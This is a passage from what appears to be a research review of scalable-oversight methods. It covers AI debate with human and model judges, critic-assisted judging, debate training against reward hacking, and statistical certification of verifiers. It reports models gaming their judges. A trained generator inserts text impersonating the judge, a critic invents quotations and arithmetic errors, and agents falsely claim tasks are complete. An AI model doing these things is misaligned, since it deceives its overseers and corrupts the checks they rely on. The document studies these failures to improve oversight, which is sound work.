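The early successes came when debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, mostly from a university debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues got mixed results the same year. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.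 Part of the early gain therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judges couldn't otherwise see. Someone checking an agent's code usually has a different problem, because they can open every file but can't tell which line is wrong.

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants in each experiment started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge a statement about US policy on them in the 1970s.

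Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In a separate group of 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), so debate did move people away from mistaken beliefs. But this group alone doesn't establish that debate made them more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time, because the 95% Wilson interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%.

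The results were more encouraging when the team added people who had read a debate before discussing it with others. In this larger sample, 61.3% were right after reading. Confidence was also informative. Among judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct. At a threshold of 85%, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. An operator could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but about one in four confident verdicts would still be wrong.

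Language models gained less consistently:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

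The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to gain than people did. To make the comparison fairer, the team also instructed models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate corrected some judges but not others. Among judges given a mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction.

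The gap in ability between debater and judge may also matter. Claude Opus 4.5 was only somewhat stronger than the proprietary judges, and a judge nearly as good as the debaters gains little from their arguments. Gemma was much weaker and may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the gap is moderate, but they didn't vary the gap deliberately, and human judges benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest.

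### What juries added

Voudouris's proposal of a jury depends on jurors making different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they grouped people's individual answers and took a majority vote, 43.1% of the group verdicts were right before the debate and 62.5% were right after it. When they weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, 63.0% of the members were right before talking and 62.2% were right afterwards.

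Discussion among model judges could lower accuracy. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges who disagreed with the majority tended to give in, whether or not they were right. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model.

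Mixed panels varied the personas in their prompts as well as the models, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. A more serious limitation is that the debaters argued for statements assigned in advance, so they could not search for a question that most of the jury would get wrong, which is the attack a jury is supposed to prevent.

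### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky and colleagues studied tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, but a stronger model wrote the answer. A second model, the critic, may agree with the answer or object to it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics to their original programming problems and grid puzzles.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which treats correct and incorrect answers as equally important. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when giving it with how often the judge gives it when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375. The results were:

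| Task | Debaters and judge | Judge sees answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
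| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On the grid puzzles, and on programming with the larger Qwen models, a single critique raised the score by at least 14 points compared with showing the judge only the answer. Further rounds of argument made little difference. Most of the gain over consultancy came from fewer false accepts, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejects barely changed. For the same Qwen pair, adding a second consultant used as much compute as adding a critic, but the score stayed lower. The size of the gain depends on the prompt, and for this pair it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge got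 simpler instructions.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics as a success because the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate didn't improve its verdicts. Debate only avoided the harm done by consultancy, which persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers.

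Elasky and colleagues explain the results of the original five pairings by proposing that a critic helps if the critic and the judge each meet a condition. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge or less than one point better. Models were better at checking than at solving in every pairing, so that advantage alone was not enough to predict success.

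The judge also has to check the critique itself. The team reviewed transcripts and reported how often judges who reached correct verdicts had done any checking of their own. In the successful pairings, the judge had checked in at least 91% of these debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it mostly summarized what the critic had written. We can't tell from these data whether either condition would be enough alone, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

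In the later account, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably just "rubber stamping" a better critic. On one measure of accuracy, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must reflect harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong, but a judge that worked out the answers for itself should have resisted the critic's mistakes better. The reported rates of checking cover only correct verdicts, so both accounts could be true if judges check sound critiques but go along with unsound ones.

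In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. An operator can therefore estimate in advance how much a critic will help by testing the critic and the judge separately on tasks with known answers. This applies when the critic is free to agree. A commenter on the later account objected that a format like this is really a grader with extra support rather than a debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence that an honest second opinion helps, but they don't show what happens when the critic benefits from misleading the judge.

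### When people defer to the model

A person can appear to oversee a model while mostly trusting it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people could chat with a language model while answering difficult questions. This wasn't a debate, but it influenced research on scalable oversight because people and model together did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken 4.5 turns in the conversation on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who didn't consult the model did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

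This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 75%, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, their accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and accuracy falls towards the model's 75%. In the 2022 data, the pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read. This fits the explanation, since nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

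Recchia and colleagues also tested a very short form of debate with 192 people and the model GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. This last group's accuracy was not significantly different from the model's, so reading both sides gave people no advantage over accepting the model's answer.

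In a longer experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew that most but not all of the answers were right. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up, while GPT-4 itself had answered 75% of the questions correctly.

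Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten a frontier model acting as an open consultant. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because their consultant had to defend an assigned statement that was false half the time. People who trusted it completely would have been right only half the time. In ordinary use a model is right more often than that, so trusting it is more tempting and much harder to improve on.

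### Does the judge stay accurate when debaters train to win?

A lone model can learn to exploit a judge that supplies its reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, tests whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the work and its verdict is the reward. The team used competition mathematics problems because a program could check the final answers, but kept those answers out of the debate training. One attempt went like this:

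1. A generator, which the team calls Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique. Bob is the same model as Alice with a different prompt.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes accept the solution, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

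Both roles trained the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Training never changed the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the key.

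More importantly, after accuracy peaked, the judge without a critic accepted more and more solutions while fewer and fewer were correct, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. Someone training on problems without an answer key can't see the peak, so they can't know when to stop.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If CA and CR are the numbers of correct accepts and correct rejects, and FA and FR the numbers of false ones,

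MCC = (CA × CR − FA × FR) / √[(CA + FA)(CA + FR)(CR + FA)(CR + FR)].

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. If a judge accepts 63 of 70 correct solutions and 6 of 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69. If the generator then learns to make every solution more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate rises from 69% to 92% but the MCC falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed high for much longer with one.

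The lone generator began inserting remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it stopped checking the work. The impersonation didn't develop in debate, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

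The team made the learning rate four times lower in debate to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Alice therefore changed more slowly, which alone could explain some of the delay in judge hacking. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

The critic mattered more when the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator hacked the weakened judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further, making her almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and one critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, much as in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Further argument seems useful mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

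### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting how much the critic, Bob, could write. Without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge gave too much weight to length. According to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this.

Even with the 150-word limit, Bob's criticism was not always honest. The standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward came only from rejections. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and wrote in capitals. The limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

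The team defends some of this by pointing to Bob's limited role. After training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so a dishonest critique does no direct harm if it pushes Alice to write better solutions. That defense doesn't apply when someone uses the verdict itself to decide whether a particular patch is ready, because a critic that gets good work rejected has then produced a false reject.

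A further experiment suggests that honest criticism was hard to learn in this setting. The team used the answer key to train Bob on two tasks. He learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect well, but he improved very slowly when his reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth. This may be because the judge was hard to sway or because its votes were too noisy to learn from. The result gives little support to Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

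### Where other training experiments differ

Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics in 2026, with a weaker model as judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. Their model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, could already solve nearly all the problems in their easier dataset. The Google DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially harder. The Google team used stronger models and harder problems, and updated all of the model's parameters.

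In both experiments, the critic exploited the judge when left unchecked. The generator's accuracy rose in one experiment but collapsed in the Google team's early runs without word limits. Either outcome is possible in principle. Suppose the critic's attacks persuade the judge to reject nearly everything, so that it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training that compares solutions with one another will favour them. If the critic improves until both acceptance rates are near zero, the generator has nothing left to learn from. A rise in the generator's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the judge's verdicts are accurate.

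Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages through prover-estimator debate. In this format, one side splits a claim into parts and the other gives a probability for each. They started with models of one billion parameters, then tried three and eight billion. A stronger language model supplied the right answers for the parts, and the estimator learned directly from these. The prover learned from reward.

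The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. In a sample debate, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%. Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, which they consider a structural problem, not just a matter of scale.

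Guan and Hou found that their trained prover remained almost identical to the model it started from. Their experiment therefore showed that small models failed to learn the game, not that a capable prover found a dishonest strategy. They write that the results do not refute the theory, and they list the models' size, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the limitations. The result does count against assuming that a format with a good equilibrium will be easy to train, but it leaves open whether stronger models would reach that equilibrium.

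### Is the opponent anything more than a brake?

Proponents of debate expect an opponent to help by finding the decisive flaw in an answer. The opponent might also help as a regularizer, meaning something that keeps training from pushing a model towards extreme outputs. A generator that faces only a judge is rewarded for any unusual phrasing the judge overrates. A critic that attacks everything reduces that reward, even if it never finds a real mistake. The generator then has to rely on the answers that most reliably survive attack, which on mathematics problems are usually correct solutions.

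Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a result in 2026 that fits this reading. Instead of training models, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. To imitate training, the team drew n solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one with the best score. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), the probability of keeping the one with rank r is

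(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the best-scoring solution is selected 18% of the time, and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. Raising n therefore simulates a generator more strongly optimized to score well with the judge. The team could also simulate a more strongly optimized critic by selecting the most damaging critiques.

On programming problems with no critic, a generator that tried harder to please the judge won more often but was right less often. Adding an ordinary critic was enough to remove this effect. Making the critic try harder too made almost no difference to accuracy, on these problems or on grid puzzles and formal proofs. However, the main analysis covered only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit from the critic's extra effort.

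Some of the Google team's results also fit the duller explanation. With the weakened judge, the team prompted Bob to steer the judge towards the wrong conclusion. Later in training, Bob was inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge was less accurate than with an ordinary critic, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same. Bob's contribution in those runs therefore can't have been mainly accurate criticism of Alice's mistakes.

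Other results count against the idea that any steady source of objections is enough. In the Google team's preliminary experiments with critics that didn't learn alongside Alice, the generator did no better than with no critic, or did worse. The conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results may come from the difference between selection and training. Selection only picks among solutions a model already writes, separately for each problem, while training can lead it to a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that never changes can't learn to answer such a trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks of this kind.

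A learning critic therefore probably does more than slow the generator down, but the experiments don't show the benefit that the theory predicts. In theory, debate greatly reduces the judge's work by narrowing a dispute to one small point that the judge can settle. In the Google experiment, the judge read a whole solution and a short critique, and it could already solve two-thirds of the problems by itself. Guan and Hou did use repeated splitting, but their models never learned to split a claim sensibly. Slowing the generator down may be enough for someone who only wants to improve it, but getting a verdict on work that the judge couldn't otherwise assess requires the opponent to find the flaw.

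### What mathematics and quiz questions leave out

Researchers test judges on mathematics, programming and factual questions because they need to know the right answer to score the judge. These tasks can reveal failures clearly, and a judge that a critic can mislead about arithmetic is unlikely to do better on a research plan. Success on these tasks is weaker evidence that a judge will be accurate on questions of taste or priorities, where, unlike in a calculation, there may be no plain fact to contradict a flattering argument.

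Mathematics is in one respect a hard case for debate. The Google team's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, so if Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge still didn't know whether the answer was wrong and might have had to solve the problem itself. A judge asked to assess the reasoning could have stopped at the faulty step. Debate might therefore work better on tasks where one exposed flaw settles the verdict, such as checking whether a program is secure, but none of these experiments tested that.

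The quiz questions that Carro and colleagues used were hard because few people know the facts, not because they require long chains of reasoning. A debate can supply a missing fact in 100 words, but it may not be able to convey why a 5,000-line program is safe. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them, so the answers counted as correct rest on the researchers' judgment.

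When a task has no known answer, the largest problem is that developers can't measure whether the debate is working. They would still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but a balanced record doesn't show that the right side is winning. The Google team could tell that its word limits preserved accuracy only because it had the answers. For open-ended tasks, the team suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. However, a model trained on open-ended requests has already learned to fool both its own judge and a stronger one kept out of training, so high scores from the stronger judge would not prove that the debate had kept the model honest.

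## When can a certificate be relied on?

A certificate is a recorded pass that someone else builds on. Moya and colleagues proved that no one can determine from a verifier's verdicts how many of its passes are wrong. Relying on a certificate therefore requires outside knowledge of how often the verifier is wrong and how much harm a wrong pass would do.

### Measuring the error rates

Suppose a model judge passes 80% of an agent's patches. The share of correct patches may be quite different, because the judge accepts some wrong patches and rejects some good ones. Let p be the share that are correct, t the true-accept rate (the probability that the judge accepts a correct patch) and a the false-accept rate. The judge then passes pt + (1 − p)a of all patches, and solving for p gives

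p = (observed pass rate − a) / (t − a).

Suppose a verifier passes 80% of all outputs and accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it accepts 20% of incorrect outputs, the estimated share of outputs that are correct is 80%, and 5% of passes are wrong. If it accepts 50% of incorrect outputs, the estimate falls to 67%, and about 21% of passes are wrong. An operator who sees only the pass rate can't tell these cases apart. When the true-accept and false-accept rates are close together, small errors in measuring them produce large errors in the estimate.

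*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) builds a certification test on this correction. People label a small sample of outputs as correct or wrong, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels gives estimates of t and a. The judge then assesses a much larger sample alone. The operator chooses the highest tolerable failure rate, α, and certifies the model only if the judge passes a larger share of outputs than it plausibly would for a model that fails that often.

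A model with a failure rate of exactly α would have an average pass rate of L = (1 − α)t + αa. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that fails too often, the required pass rate is

L + 1.645 × √[L(1 − L)/n + α²a(1 − a)/m_w + (1 − α)²t(1 − t)/m_c],

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge assessed, and m_w and m_c are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the labelled sample. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Take an α of 25%, a true-accept rate of 95% and a false-accept rate of 20%, measured on 25 wrong and 75 correct outputs. L is 76.3%, and with 10,000 further verdicts the required pass rate is 80.8%. If the operator knew the judge's rates exactly, 77.0% would be enough. Most of the safety margin therefore comes from having only 100 human labels, and collecting more verdicts from the judge would hardly reduce it.

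Feng and colleagues also prove that the judge is worth using only if it is accurate enough. Otherwise, the operator does better to rely on the 100 labels alone. Their test certifies a model's overall failure rate, so it doesn't show that any particular output is correct. It also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labelled outputs come from the same source as the rest.

An operator who cares only about accepted work can audit a random sample of it. If a share e of the accepted items are wrong, the probability that n audits find no errors is (1 − e)^n. For 300 audits and an error rate of 1%, this probability is just under 5%, so if 300 audits find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no errors. If 300 audits find one error, the bound is about 1.6%.

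The sample has to be random, because patches that look suspicious or are quick to review may have a different error rate from the rest. Audits are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If one accepted patch in 1,000 would email everyone's salary to the whole company, a random sample of 300 would contain no such patch about 74% of the time.

### When certificates expire

The audit bound applies only to the agent that produced the audited work. Iyengar found that the same tests can accept a much larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, so an operator who upgrades the agent can't assume the old rate still holds.

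Judges trained on an older model's answers can go out of date too. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used three methods to train each of three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition mathematics problem. Both answers came from the same model. Some judges trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and others on answers from mostly newer models, which solved 42–50%.

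All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers, so outdated training data also contributed. These newer judges were still fairly good at assessing the weaker models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges trained on them. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

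These judges chose between two answers, so the results don't show how much the false-accept rate would change for a judge that passes or fails a single piece of work. They are still a good reason to measure that rate again after any change to the agent or its tasks. Singh and colleagues found that continuing to train a judge on newer answers gave a better balance between old and new models than training on only the older or only the newer answers. But a retrained judge is a new verifier, so earlier audits don't cover its passes.

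A certificate for a single piece of work expires when something it depends on changes. The system in *Who Holds the Pen?* stores each verdict with the versions of the files, inputs, validator and environment behind it. In a test with 248 deliberate changes, a variant without this record treated every outdated verdict as current. The full system marked all the affected verdicts as out of date and restored 95.8% of them by rechecking them. This only works for dependencies that someone has recorded.

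### Reviews that can stop at any time

Audits measure a verifier's performance over many pieces of work. Someone reviewing a single claim may run one check after another and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. Stopping this way normally weakens a statistical guarantee, because the reviewer will sometimes stop when chance has made the evidence look strong. Zhang and colleagues give a rule whose guarantee holds no matter when the review stops.

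In their example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one of the J requirements at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with a probability of at least 1/J. If the organizer performs each check correctly with a probability of at least c, a faulty schedule passes a round with a probability of at most

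q̄ = 1 − c/J.

The evidence for the claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organizer accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an acceptable error probability δ of 5%. If the schedule is faulty, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The organizer therefore accepts a faulty schedule at most 5% of the time, however the model answers.

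The rule can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a c of 90%, each pass multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009, so acceptance takes 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the organizer has time for 20. Each extra check can also wrongly reject a good schedule. The guaranteed probability that a correct schedule passes all 332 is 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

Stronger checks make the method practical. A standard randomized test catches a wrong product of two large matrices at least half the time. In an example with assumed human error rates, a person who runs five such tests accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Someone who multiplies the matrices directly could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time because the calculation is long. Only the five tests meet a 5% target for accepting wrong products.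 The direct calculation would also meet it if it were somewhat easier for a person, so the comparison depends on how reliable people are at each task, which nobody has measured.

The assumed bounds have to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives accurate records in a confusing form. An average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish this. The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim. If the model revises a rejected schedule, the new review has its own 5% risk. Over ten independent reviews of faulty schedules, the chance of accepting at least one could be up to 40%. The organizer could instead divide the 5% among the permitted revisions, as Hegazy and colleagues do with the rounds of a retry loop.

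A conversation without prescribed checks has no such guarantee. In simulations reported by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted without a revision were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and only 25% of the correct ones. An operator who had measured Haiku's reliability on GPQA Diamond would have badly misjudged the answers it accepted on Humanity's Last Exam.

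### Combining verifiers

Another way to strengthen a certificate is to require two different verifiers to accept the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a fixed check and a model judge must both accept, the false-accept rate can't be higher than that of the fixed check alone. Everything the pair accepts has passed the fixed check, so adding the judge can only remove work from the accepted set. This holds even if the judge is unreliable, misses the same errors as the fixed check, or follows instructions that an agent has hidden in its work.

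Suppose the fixed check accepts 5% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the judge accepts 40% of wrong patches and rejects 20% of correct ones. Requiring both to accept a patch lets through 2% of wrong patches if their errors are independent, and 5% if the judge accepts every wrong patch that the fixed check accepts. But it also rejects between 20% and 30% of correct patches.

Rejecting correct work can make accepted work less reliable in a loop that retries after every rejection. With the fixed check alone, an agent that gets 30% of its attempts right ends up with about 89% of its accepted work correct. Adding a judge that rejects half of the correct patches that pass the check, but none of the wrong ones, leaves the false-accept rate per attempt at 5% but lowers the correct share of accepted work to about 79%. This happens because the agent retries more often and so has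 more chances to get a wrong patch accepted. An operator should therefore measure what the judge rejects before adding it to a loop.

A majority vote doesn't provide even the per-attempt guarantee. If a fixed check and two model judges vote, the two judges can mistakenly pass a patch that the check rejected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows how easily different judges can make the same mistake. It compares language models with two classifiers, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers without explanations. All the judges assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a grading criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels.

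The language models usually made the same mistakes that the classifiers made most confidently, even though the two kinds of judge work very differently. On the 84 mistakes that one classifier, Jev, made with the most confidence, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

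Pooling the judges' verdicts never reliably beat the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried cascades, in which a language model judges only the cases where a classifier is unsure. With the cheaper language models, cascades gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

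Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On the benchmarks where several people labelled each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items where those people disagreed. The judges may also have lacked grading conventions that the human raters knew. These possibilities make the results weaker evidence about tasks with a definite right answer, although Iyengar and Zhou found shared mistakes among judges of mathematics too.

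Better ways of combining scores help when only a minority of judges fail. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can shift a panel's average score without limit, while a robust estimate can tolerate corruption of up to half the panel. For example, if four judges give scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8 and a faulty one outputs 1,000, the average is 206 but the median is 8. The median will still be wrong if most of the judges overlook the same bug.

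### Separating the agent from its verifier

These measurements help only if the agent cannot influence the verdict, so it must not write the check, alter it or supply the values it relies on. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a value can come from the wrong place even in carefully written software. Their log was meant to record which gate made each decision, but the software read the name from a label on the gate itself, so a gate could have logged a decision under another gate's name. They fixed this by using the name that the surrounding software had already looked up.

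*Who Holds the Pen?* tests SpecHarness, a system that separates what an agent proposes from what the system records as done. SpecHarness turns the written instructions into a list of requirements, each linked to the passage it came from. The agent can plan, act and ask to finish, but only evidence from approved validators can change a requirement's status. The agent may finish once every mandatory requirement has a current pass. Requirements that are too vague to check remain advice to the agent.

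The tests ran seven models on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files. Without SpecHarness, the models claimed to have completed tasks more often than they officially passed them, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. With it, the average share of runs that ended in an accepted but false completion fell from 32.8% to 12.8%, and the official pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%.

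SpecHarness also gives agents feedback and lets them repair their work, so separation alone doesn't explain the whole improvement. A comparison using GPT-5.6 Sol better shows how much separation contributes. Without the rule that only validated evidence may change a requirement's status, false completions rose from 6.9% to 25.3% of runs, while the pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%. These figures are also approximate because the versions weren't matched for compute.

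A stricter system isn't necessarily better. When validators could block work without first being shown to be reliable enough to do so, false completions fell slightly further, to 5.7%. But the system preserved only 90.3% of the successes the agent had achieved without SpecHarness, down from 96.8%.

Even with full separation, at least 15% of the runs that SpecHarness accepted across the seven models failed the official tests. Separation prevents an agent from declaring its own success, but it doesn't catch violations of requirements that nobody wrote down or that no validator can observe. It also doesn't make the agent's and verifier's errors independent. If one language model writes the payroll program and another writes the tests, both may misread the holiday rule in the same way.

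### Settings that can survive an error

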